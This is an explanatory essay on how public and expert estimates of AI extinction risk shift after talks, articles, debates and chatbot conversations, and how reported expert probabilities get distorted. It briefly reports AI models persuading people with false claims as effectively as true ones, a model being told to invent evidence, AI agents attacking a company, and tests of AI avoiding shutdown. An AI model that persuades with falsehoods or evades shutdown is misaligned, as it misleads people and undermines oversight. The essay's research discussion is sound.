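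Another explanation is that a question reminds people of the gap between what they do and what they think they should do, and they act to close it. Wilding and her colleagues describe an unpublished experiment that fits this explanation better. People received a questionnaire about bowel cancer screening, the same questionnaire with £5 for returning it, or one on an unrelated subject. The first group returned 97.8% of their screening kits, compared with 94.3% of the paid group and 94.5% of the third. The researchers reason that the payment gave people an easy explanation for filling in the form, so they felt less need to live up to their answers. If so, the paid panels that many polls about AI rely on may be less affected by the questions than volunteers at a public talk. But the evidence for this explanation is modest too.

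### Sticking to a number

People may defend a number once they have stated it, especially in front of others. If they do, a survey before a talk could reduce the talk's effect. Someone who ticks "5–20%" beforehand might tick it again afterward to avoid looking easily swayed.

Some evidence suggests that earlier answers pull later ones towards them. In the chart experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who had predicted too high or too low a figure tended to err in the same direction when they recalled it later, and the two errors matched in direction for 75.9% of the data points. The pull was slight, since people who predicted on charts still remembered the data better than people who hadn't predicted. Stating a number may not have caused it. Someone who assumes that few Hispanic voters chose the Republican candidate could predict too low a figure and later, because of the same assumption,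 remember the actual figure as too low.

Other results are evidence against the idea that answering makes people stubborn. The students in Frankfurt learned more about populations when they had first committed to a guess. Spangenberg and colleagues report that an earlier test did not support the idea that people change their behaviour to match an answer they have given.

But people can easily give up a guess about Belgium's population once the right number is on the screen. Nobody can show a person who says 1% for extinction that they are wrong, and the subject may be tied to their politics or their job. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction from AI nearly as much after months of argument as at the start, although the institute had expected their estimates to converge. They may have been defending the figures they had submitted,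 or they may have found each other's arguments weak. Every participant had to give figures, so there was no comparison group that could separate these explanations.

### Four groups

The Solomon four-group design could measure these effects for AI risk. Researchers randomly assign people to four groups. Two groups hear a talk about AI risk and two hear a talk on something else. In each pair, only one group gives a probability of extinction from AI before the talk, but all four groups give one afterward. The averages in the table are invented.

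| Group | Asked before | Talk | Average answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | AI risk | 30% |
| B | Yes | Unrelated | 24% |
| C | No | AI risk | 31% |
| D | No | Unrelated | 20% |

Group D shows what people say when asked for the first time, without having heard the talk about AI. The earlier question alone raises the answer by 4 points (24 in group B, 20 in group D). The talk raises it by 11 points among people who had not been asked beforehand (31 in group C, 20 in group D) and by 6 points among people who had (30 in group A, 24 in group B).

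In this example, the talk shifted answers by 5 points less among people who had already given a number than among the others. This is the expected result if people stick to their first answer. If asking mainly made people listen more closely to a persuasive talk, the talk would have shifted their answers more than the others'. An ordinary pre/post survey has only group A, so it can't separate the effect of the question from the effect of the talk.

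Groups C and D should also answer an opening question of similar length, such as one about the chance of a large asteroid impact. Otherwise the comparison would mix the effect of a question about AI with the effect of taking any survey first.

Everyone in this design still gives a number at the end. If that final question leads people to overstate a tiny risk, it does so in all four groups, so comparing the groups won't reveal it. Researchers would need to end with a task that doesn't ask for a probability, such as choosing articles to read, dividing a small bonus among charities, or listing possible causes of extinction. Contacting participants again a month later would show whether any difference between the groups lasted.

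The experiment would have to be large. Researchers would need about 1,600 people, half of them asked beforehand, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the average in the review by Wilding and colleagues. They would need about 6,400 to have the same chance of detecting the 0.07 found in the better studies. An online survey with a recorded talk could reach those numbers, but a live talk in a lecture hall rarely could. Detecting whether the earlier question changed the talk's effect would take about four times as many people as detecting an effect of the same size from the question alone.

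## How estimates move in a short conversation or event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent 13 minutes arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then discussed the argument with him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

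In other studies, people's answers shifted by similar amounts, but some of those answers soon shifted most of the way back. People who already disagreed about AI barely changed their answers when they argued for weeks or months.

### An hour at Harvard

Kestin had collected objections from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, and he put them to Soares on stage. One was that large language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI. No other expert was there to argue against Soares.

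The audience answered anonymously on their phones, 129 people before the event and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people's answers across the two surveys. Of these people, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. Only the second survey asked how much people had heard or read about the arguments before that day. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing at all and chose a higher range afterwards.

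| Earlier familiarity | People | Higher | Same | Lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

The four groups started from similar estimates, so having more room to rise doesn't explain why the newcomers moved more. In the top row, the whole average change comes from nine people, who moved about 20 points each, or one box on the form. The fall among self-described experts comes from two people moving about one box each. If everyone who moves is equally likely to go up or down, two people will both go down a quarter of the time. Kestin and Soares call this result tentative and suggest that experts may have been better able to follow Kestin's objections.

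People also became surer of their answers. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a scale from 1 ("pure guess") to 5 ("firm, unchangeable view"), and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Confidence rose most, by 0.80, among those who had known a little. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%.

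People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them (correlation 0.29). Kestin and Soares read this as a sign that these people had really updated their beliefs, but the same pattern would appear if listeners had simply trusted a confident speaker.

### Other reasons the answers could have risen

Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people who changed their answers tended to go up than if they were equally likely to go either way. The figure comes from the 35 people who moved:

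(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,734

This is strong evidence against random drift, but it doesn't help explain the rise, because 29 people who raised their estimates to please the speaker would give the same ratio as 29 people he had convinced. The study also had no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of having already answered the question once. A Solomon design could separate the two effects.

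A demand effect is a serious possibility. The people who had just been on stage gave the audience the second survey in the same room, minutes after the talk, and everyone knew which answer Soares would like. If about 28 of the 89 people chose the next box up, that would be enough to raise the average by 6.4 points. A researcher could estimate this pressure by telling a random half of the audience, just before the second survey, that the organisers expected answers to rise, and telling the other half that they expected them to fall. If the two halves gave much the same answers, a demand effect would be an unlikely explanation.

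The audience had also chosen to come. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them endorsed the priority statement, compared with about 40% of the 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. People who come to a talk because they suspect the speaker is right may be easier to persuade, and the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have included some who were not persuaded. If none of those 40 changed their minds, the average rise among everyone who answered the first survey was about 4.4 points (6.4 × 89/129).

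Asking about familiarity only at the end weakens the most interesting result, the difference between newcomers and informed people. People who had just changed their minds might feel they had known very little, while those who hadn't might tick "a great deal" because the talk had told them nothing new. Either tendency would create a gradient like the one in the table even if real familiarity made no difference. Asking everyone before the talk would have avoided the problem.

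The response ranges also exaggerate the rise in the median, one of the headline figures. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as a rise from 50% to 70%. A few people near the middle moving up one range can cause that 20-point jump, so the 6-point rise in the mean better shows how far the audience moved.

Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so he had an interest in finding that talks like his change minds. The paper does report the fall among experts and lists many of these weaknesses. The researchers did not contact the audience again, so nobody knows whether the rise lasted a week.

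### Articles and videos

Before the Harvard event, the Existential Risk Observatory had run similar tests online, using news items instead of a speaker. *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (Georgiadis, 2023) describes ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, read an article or watched a video about the danger, and then estimated it again. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

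That is 6.8 points, close to the Harvard figure, but a rise from 13.5% is a bigger change than the same rise from 50%. Odds make the two results easier to compare. The odds given by Georgiadis's participants rose 63%, from about 0.16 to 0.25, while those given by the whole Harvard audience rose 29%. If the Harvard newcomers started near the audience's average of 50%, their 12-point rise is also an increase of about 63% in odds. The close match is partly luck, but most of the online participants were probably newcomers too, since over 90% of them hadn't named AI as a possible cause of extinction beforehand.

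The Observatory also asked people to list three likely causes of extinction before and after reading an item. It counted the item as effective for anyone who ranked AI higher the second time or named it only then. By this measure, the items raised awareness in 26% to 64% of participants, averaging 40%. But people who have just read about extinction from AI will probably list it whatever they believe. The measure also had no category for people who moved AI down the list, so random changes alone would have produced some apparent successes.

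In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans. Its *AI x-risk in the news* reports that average estimates rose after every item, by about 4 to 11 points, and that concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets had more influence. More than 80% of participants who saw an item from The Economist, CNBC, CNN or Time had some trust in that outlet, compared with roughly 58% for Fox News, whose items did least to get people to list AI.

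The probability estimates don't fit this explanation well. The Fox News video raised them by about 8 points, as much as The Economist did. The largest rise and one of the smallest both followed articles in Time, one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later wrote the book with Soares, and one by Barten and Yampolskiy. Readers' trust in Time can't account for the difference between them. With only 50 people per item, that difference may be due to chance. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 15 points, each average would have a margin of error of about 4 points, and a gap of 7 points between the highest and lowest of seven such averages would not be unusual.

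None of these surveys had a control group or a follow-up. Georgiadis notes that in earlier research about half of such effects lasted. The samples came from Prolific and were unweighted, and a reader of her summary pointed out that 74% of Prolific's users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump. The participants were less self-selected than the Harvard audience in one respect, because they had signed up for paid surveys rather than a talk about extinction.

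### Ten minutes on a doorstep

The best evidence that a short conversation can change people for months comes from a study of prejudice. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, Broockman and Kalla (2016) worked with canvassers who went door to door in Miami. The canvassers asked voters what they thought of a law protecting transgender people from discrimination and showed them a video with arguments on both sides. They then asked voters to recall being judged for being different and to consider whether transgender people might have similar experiences. The conversations took about ten minutes and ended with voters saying whether they had changed their minds.

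Before the canvassers set out, 1,825 voters filled in an online survey. Broockman and Kalla randomly assigned half of them to this conversation and half to one about recycling. The experiment followed the 501 people in both groups who came to the door. People who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't, so it matters that everyone in the comparison had opened it.

The researchers also tried to prevent demand effects. They presented the surveys as general opinion research by a university, with no visible link to the canvassers, and hid the few relevant questions among dozens of others. They checked the answers for signs that anyone had connected the surveys to the canvassers and found none.

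Voters who had the conversation about transgender people felt about 10 points more positive towards them on a survey scale than the other group did. For comparison, Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians warmed by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012. The difference between the groups was still there after three days, three weeks, six weeks and three months. Six weeks after the conversation, the researchers showed everyone an advertisement attacking such laws. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the gap between them remained, and by three months the effect of the advertisement had faded.

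Canvassing resembles street epistemology in that both get people to explain their own views. But the Miami conversations were about feelings towards other people, and voters could draw on memories of being judged, whereas nobody has a memory that helps them estimate the probability of extinction. When researchers later instructed AI systems to use this style of persuasion on political issues, it worked less well than telling them to be persuasive.

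### Arguing with a chatbot

Experiments on conspiracy theories are closer to the AI question, since they measure how strongly a person believes a factual claim. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had people describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their belief from 0 to 100. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed each person's reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average compared with a control group that talked to the model about something else, and the effect remained two months later.

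That is 20% of the starting belief, so someone who began at 80 would end at about 64, still more inclined to believe the theory than not. The psychologist Robbie Sutton points out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone's belief in conspiracy theories* that most participants still believed the theory. The 20% figure comes from the original paper, which counted 2,190 believers. In September 2026 the researchers added correction files to the study's archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, and the revised abstract gives 2,044 people in the main analyses.

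A chatbot can show someone that a document they rely on is forged, or explain why a building fell. Soares had no comparable evidence for his audience because his claim was about the future. Political opinions may therefore be a better comparison for AI risk, since people also disagree about which facts would settle political questions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to AI models about political issues and rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinions 41% to 52% more than reading a 200-word message by the same model. If this holds for AI risk, a discussion like the one at Harvard should move people more than an article does. Comparing the Harvard and Observatory studies can't test that, because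 their audiences, questions and starting points differed.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders on ten questions of British policy. Each participant chatted by text without being told whether they were talking to a person. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject. Ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI models by about 13.

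The Harvard rise of 6.4 points is within the range for human persuaders. The comparison is inexact, because the persuaders' figures measure agreement with a policy rather than probability, and already subtract the change in a control group. Still, the Harvard result needs no special explanation, such as unusually strong arguments about AI, because a prepared person can move a willing listener's answer by about as much on many subjects.

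### What is left months later

The studies that contacted people again disagree about how much of the change lasts. None of them concerned AI risk.

| Conversation | Change at first | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Canvassing about transgender people | About 10 points | Still present after 3 months |
| Chatbot against a conspiracy theory | Belief about 20% lower | Still present after 2 months |
| Chatbot on political issues (2025) | Varied by model | 36–42% of the effect after 1 month |
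| AI persuaders on policy (2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5–10 months |
| Human persuaders on policy (2026) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points after 5–10 months, too small to detect |

The study with the longest follow-up found the smallest effect, but time probably doesn't explain all of the difference. The canvassing effect showed little sign of fading over three months, while the effect in the 2025 experiment shrank by more than half in one month. People constantly hear about policy questions, often from the other side, and each new argument may move them back toward their earlier view. Few people in Miami would have heard much about transgender people in the weeks after the canvassing, and fewer still would have met someone who argued for their old view in the same personal way.

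Estimates of extinction risk from AI are probably more like policy opinions in this respect, because the subject has been in the news regularly since 2023. If the Harvard audience's 6.4-point shift faded as quickly as the shifts in opinion did in the 2025 experiment, 2.3 to 2.7 points would have remained in April. If it faded at the rate found for human persuaders in the 2026 study, less than half a point would remain by the following winter.

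The follow-ups also give some indication of how much demand effects matter. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues argued that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This argument is reasonable for the 1.9 points that lasted but weaker for the other 11, some of which may have been politeness that ended with the conversation. The participants were also paid volunteers, and the researchers had preregistered the main experiments but not the follow-up.

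### Two months, four months

An hour can add 12 points to a newcomer's estimate, but four months of argument barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI. They had that time to read and answer each other's reasons in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which has twice tested whether months of argument bring people who disagree about AI risk closer together. One possible explanation for the small change was that participants had many other risks to consider and may not have spent long enough on AI.

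In April and May 2023, the institute therefore brought together 22 people to work on AI alone. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters. The other 11 were experts concerned about AI, many of them from the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risks seriously. Over eight weeks they read, wrote and held video calls. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which included both extinction and a collapse lasting a million years.

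| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The arguments may have changed estimates even less than these figures suggest. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the lack of agreement.

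However, the sceptics look more stubborn than they were when the changes are measured in percentage points. If a sceptic at 0.10% had been as convinced by the arguments as the Harvard newcomers, whose odds rose by 63%, that sceptic would have ended at only 0.16%. The sceptics' median odds actually rose by 20%. The concerned group's median odds fell from 1:3 to 1:4, which is proportionally about as large a change as the whole Harvard audience's. An hour at Harvard and eight weeks of argument therefore changed the odds by roughly similar proportions. The Harvard change looks much larger in percentage points because that audience started near 50%, where a small change in odds moves the probability by many points.

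The groups in the collaboration started much further apart. Their odds differed by a factor of more than 300 at the start and about 200 at the end. Participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found was about tests of whether AI systems could operate on their own and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 points to 21.5.

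The two groups disagreed mostly because of general beliefs that predate their views on AI. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of a widespread species would be surprising, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, which the sceptics thought was a poor way to forecast anything. The groups' median estimates were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned, when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being.

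### Why newcomers might move more

There is a simple reason for informed people to change less. Suppose a person's estimate is an average of what each argument they have heard suggests, with equal weight on each. Someone who has heard 5 arguments that together suggest 50%, and then hears 5 new ones that suggest 90%, should move to 70%. Someone who has already heard 50 arguments should move only to about 54%:

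(50 × 50% + 5 × 90%) / 55 ≈ 53.6%

Someone who already knows 50 arguments shouldn't change their estimate at all if the five they hear are among them. The people at Harvard who had read a lot had probably come across Soares's arguments before, perhaps in his own book. If so, the pattern in the table is what we would expect from sensible people, and is not evidence that informed people are closed-minded.

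In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI models' advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. These figures compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how far each group moved in total, but they fit the idea that a large amount of information has more effect on people who know little about the issue.

The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are a problem for this account. Most were generalist forecasters, not AI experts, and they spent 80 hours on material that must have included arguments new to them. If they averaged in the same way, their estimates should have moved a long way. One possible answer is that they had already given many similar arguments little weight. Someone who has heard a hundred failed predictions of disaster can discount the next one without knowing anything about AI. Another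 is that they also heard objections from ten allies who had time to work them out. The Harvard audience heard objections only from a moderator, and Soares had the chance to answer each one.

Commitment could also matter. The forecasters' peers knew which side they were on, while the Harvard audience answered anonymously, and 39% of the matched respondents changed their answers. To test whether familiarity itself makes the difference, a researcher could give a random half of a group of newcomers the main arguments on both sides a week before a talk. If those newcomers changed their estimates less than the others, familiarity would be a good explanation for the Harvard pattern.

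### Learning or deference

A person who raises their estimate after a talk may have understood an argument and found it convincing. They may also have deferred to Soares because he has studied the subject for years and they haven't. Deferring can be sensible, but a person who deferred should move back when an equally impressive speaker disagrees, while a person who learned the argument can repeat it, apply it to a new case and notice when an opponent has answered it.

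Studies of conspiracy beliefs give some support to the idea that people change their minds because they learn something. In PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with an AI model, and the conversations reduced belief whether or not participants recognised it as AI. A comment in the article attributes the effect to good, tailored reasoning far more than to who delivers it. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied the conversation in eight ways to find out why it worked, and the effect persisted under most of the changes. If people had been deferring to a machine they thought was clever, hiding or changing its identity should have made more difference.

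The political experiments are less reassuring. Across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in 2026, the average number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very closely how far opinions moved. The AI models made about 37 claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the models to the length and speed of human messages, the models made about 12 claims and were no more persuasive than the best-prepared debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants' sense that their conversation partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

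So people were responding to something in the content, but they couldn't tell good content from bad. It's hard to call this learning, even if no one deferred to an authority. But persuasion doesn't require falsehoods. In the 2025 experiment, telling one of the AI models to invent evidence didn't make it more persuasive. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot changed opinions although 95.7% of its claims passed an accuracy check. Telling people that it was trying to persuade them reduced its effect. The Harvard audience knew from the book's title what Soares would argue, so many of them probably discounted his case a little before he began.

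There is little evidence on AI risk itself. A master's dissertation at Oxford, described in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, surveyed 1,200 Americans and found that fear and the credibility of the message were the keys to raising people's sense of the danger. Readers may find a message credible because it is well argued or because they trust its source, and the finding could reflect either. Results from the 2023 collaboration hint that even well-informed people rely on one another. One of the most informative things either group could learn by 2030 was whether its own peers had changed their minds. The institute thought this was more likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would be a sign of surprising new evidence than because people would simply want to fit in.

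An experiment could test the two explanations. Researchers could record four versions of a short talk on AI risk, with a well-known scientist and an unknown speaker each giving one version with a strong argument and one with an argument that contains a clear mistake. They would assign listeners to versions at random, ask for their estimates in an apparently unrelated survey, and ask again a month later. If listeners are learning, their estimates should move more after the strong argument, whoever gives it, whereas deference should produce larger changes after the scientist's talks, with or without the mistake. Many listeners would probably miss the mistake, since people in the political experiments were poor at telling true claims from false ones.

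## How audiences take a probability stated by an expert

Most people hear a probability of extinction from AI as someone else's claim, usually in the news. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes two claims about this risk that reached the public in one week of September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their work could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He gave no probability, but Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic safety researcher whose estimate Gold objected to, then did. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes his post: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

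Other experts gave figures that autumn. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a much higher one in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans at about 50% and comparing the odds to a coin flip. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports an estimate by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, from a series of filmed interviews with current and former AI lab staff. The other two figures in the table are less well sourced. Alex Turner's comes from an article in the tabloid RadarOnline, *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026), about his speech at a conference on 23 October. Marcus Williams's is reported second-hand in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*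 (2026).

| Expert | Chance that AI kills everyone | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Ten years | None stated |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | None reported | None reported |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | One in three | Ten years | None reported |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AI Security Institute | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
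| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

The sceptics mostly answered without numbers. The optimists in the Los Angeles Times article pointed out that people had fixed earlier problems, such as the Y2K bug, as they emerged, and that even a very powerful AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world. Some cynics suspected AI companies of inviting regulation that would keep out new competitors. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues.

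A very low estimate, such as 0.01%, makes a weak headline, so an audience that averages the numbers it hears will leave out most of the people who think the danger is negligible. The interview series has a similar problem, as its makers admit. They approached people through their own contacts, most of those who agreed had something to say, and members of safety teams were overrepresented.

### Ten years, three years or no date

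News reports dropped or changed Hubinger's time span within days. CBS News left it out of its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A summary above the Los Angeles Times article said "this decade", although the article itself had it right. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) changed the deadline to 2030, perhaps by combining Hubinger's number with Coxon's date.

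The difference matters. If a 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030, a little over four years away, would be:

1 − 0.9^(4.3/10) ≈ 4.4%

Hubinger probably thinks it is lower still. According to Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'*, he said the risk from current models was low, so most of his 10% presumably covers the later years.

Converting the figures to a yearly risk makes them easier to compare. Hubinger's 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, and Turner's one in three is about 4%. Williams's 70% over three years is about 33% a year. His stated probability is roughly twice Turner's, but his yearly risk is about eight times as high.

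Irving's figure can't be converted because it has no end date. He wrote that what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but not when the deaths would occur. He and Turner might agree, since someone who puts the total risk at 50% and thinks two-thirds of it falls within ten years would give Turner's answer if asked about the next decade.

Conditions can hide in the same way. Williams's 70% assumes that nobody slows AI down. Irving stated no such assumption, so his 50% presumably allows for some chance that governments will act. Suppose he thought there was a 20% chance of an effective slowdown, which would cut the risk to 10%. His estimate of the risk without one would then be:

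(50% − 0.2 × 10%) / 0.8 = 60%

A listener who wants to know whether a slowdown is worthwhile needs the 60% and the 10%, but hears only the 50%. (The inputs are invented, because Irving's essay gives the overall figure and argues for a pause.)

### "Could", "catastrophic" and "similarly bad"

CBS's headline also shows how easily wording can obscure which event a probability refers to. A "10% chance AI could kill all humans" might mean a 10% chance that it will, which is how most reports took Hubinger's post. It might also mean a 10% chance that AI becomes capable of it, which is a much weaker claim because a capability can go unused, as people's ability to start a nuclear war has so far.

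Another phrase from that week was "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". Benthall (2026) wondered what outcomes could be similarly bad in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*. A listener who pictures governments and power grids collapsing is imagining something much more survivable than extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that a process that devastates the world's institutions would need a further mechanism to kill all the survivors.

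Experts sometimes give the same number for very different events. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025, who judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if business continued as usual. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks were above 10%. The study's examples of a catastrophe were more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in losses. These are smaller events than the one Hubinger warned of, although the business-as-usual forecast sounds worse because it covers half the time.

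Some experts describe a risk without giving a number. Paul Christiano has given four separate probabilities of disaster, which show how much the answer depends on which event is being estimated. But Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him describing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Readers can't tell from this whether his estimates have risen.

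### A calculation or a judgement

When a structural engineer says a bridge has a 10% chance of failing, listeners can assume there is a calculation behind it. Hubinger, by contrast, called his figure a personal view, and Financial Express noted that it wasn't an official Anthropic estimate. Irving said he wasn't claiming precision and chose 50% to convey that experts had not resolved several basic debates about AI.

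But unresolved debates do not by themselves imply 50%. Irving writes that survival depends on what AI systems can do, what they are motivated to do and how people act. Suppose each of these is an independent toss-up. If everyone dies only when all three go badly, the chance of that is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If any one going badly is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Irving's 50% must therefore also reflect his judgement of how the three factors combine, and a listener who doubts the figure should ask him about that judgement.

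International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also reports that Geoffrey Hinton endorsed a figure of 10%. His figure has the same limits, since he added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to disregard such figures for that reason.

AI Impacts gives a more modest defence of such guesses in its FAQ. Even if the numbers are rough, researchers' answers show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction. People have often assumed that none do, which would be a strong reason for the public to relax if it were true. On this view, a listener can learn from Hubinger's 10% that someone who works on the problem every day considers the danger serious, but not that the danger is 10% rather than 2%.

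### The surveys that speakers cite

Speakers who want more than one person's opinion usually cite AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three similar questions. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the result for the general question from the latest round, published in September 2026. All the questions in the table asked for the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

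| Cause in the question | Year of answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances | 2024 | 10% | 18.3% |

A speaker could correctly cite any of these survey figures, from 5% to 19.4%, as long as they didn't call it the chance of extinction alone.

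The median for the general question doubled between 2023 and 2024, but opinion may have moved much less. The mean rose by only about 2 points. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave an answer of at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024 the share was 51% for the three questions combined. A small rise that takes this share past 50% would be enough to double the median.

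Researchers gave the newest answers in December 2024, before AI agents attacked a company and before Coxon resigned, so the answers also aren't a reaction to the events of 2026. A newspaper reader who saw the results in September could easily have thought they were.

Only about 10% of the 19,874 addresses that received an invitation produced a response, down from 15% in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. AI Impacts answers this concern well for 2023 by pointing out that the invitation described the subject as the future of AI progress, without mentioning risk, and that people who said they had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else. The sample probably also underrepresents the people closest to the newest systems, because its organisers recruit from authors at six academic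 venues, where researchers at the leading AI companies now publish less.

A median also doesn't show how widely the answers vary. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the 2023 data that the middle 90% of researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Every figure in the table of experts' statements falls within that range, as would a statement that there is no risk.

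People who check an expert's number with chatbots will see much less disagreement than they would among experts. Kauk asked 241 AI models the 2023 survey's general question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk thinks their answers probably repeat what people have published, so they aren't independent evidence. Someone who hears 10% on the news and gets 10% from a chatbot may think a second source has confirmed it, when both figures could come from the same few surveys and articles.

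Researchers' high estimates of the risk don't show what they want done about it. When asked in 2024 which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The surveys asked different questions, so the results can't show how far opinion has moved.

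### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts may worry that admitting how uncertain their numbers are will make people stop listening. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People read a figure on a subject such as unemployment or migration, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that it could be somewhat higher or lower.

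Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words. This suggests that people would trust a speaker who said "somewhere between 2% and 30%" more than one who said "about 10%, though it could be higher or lower". But the experiments used official statistics, which have a true value and fairly narrow ranges. People might take a range from 2% to 30% as an admission that the speaker doesn't know.

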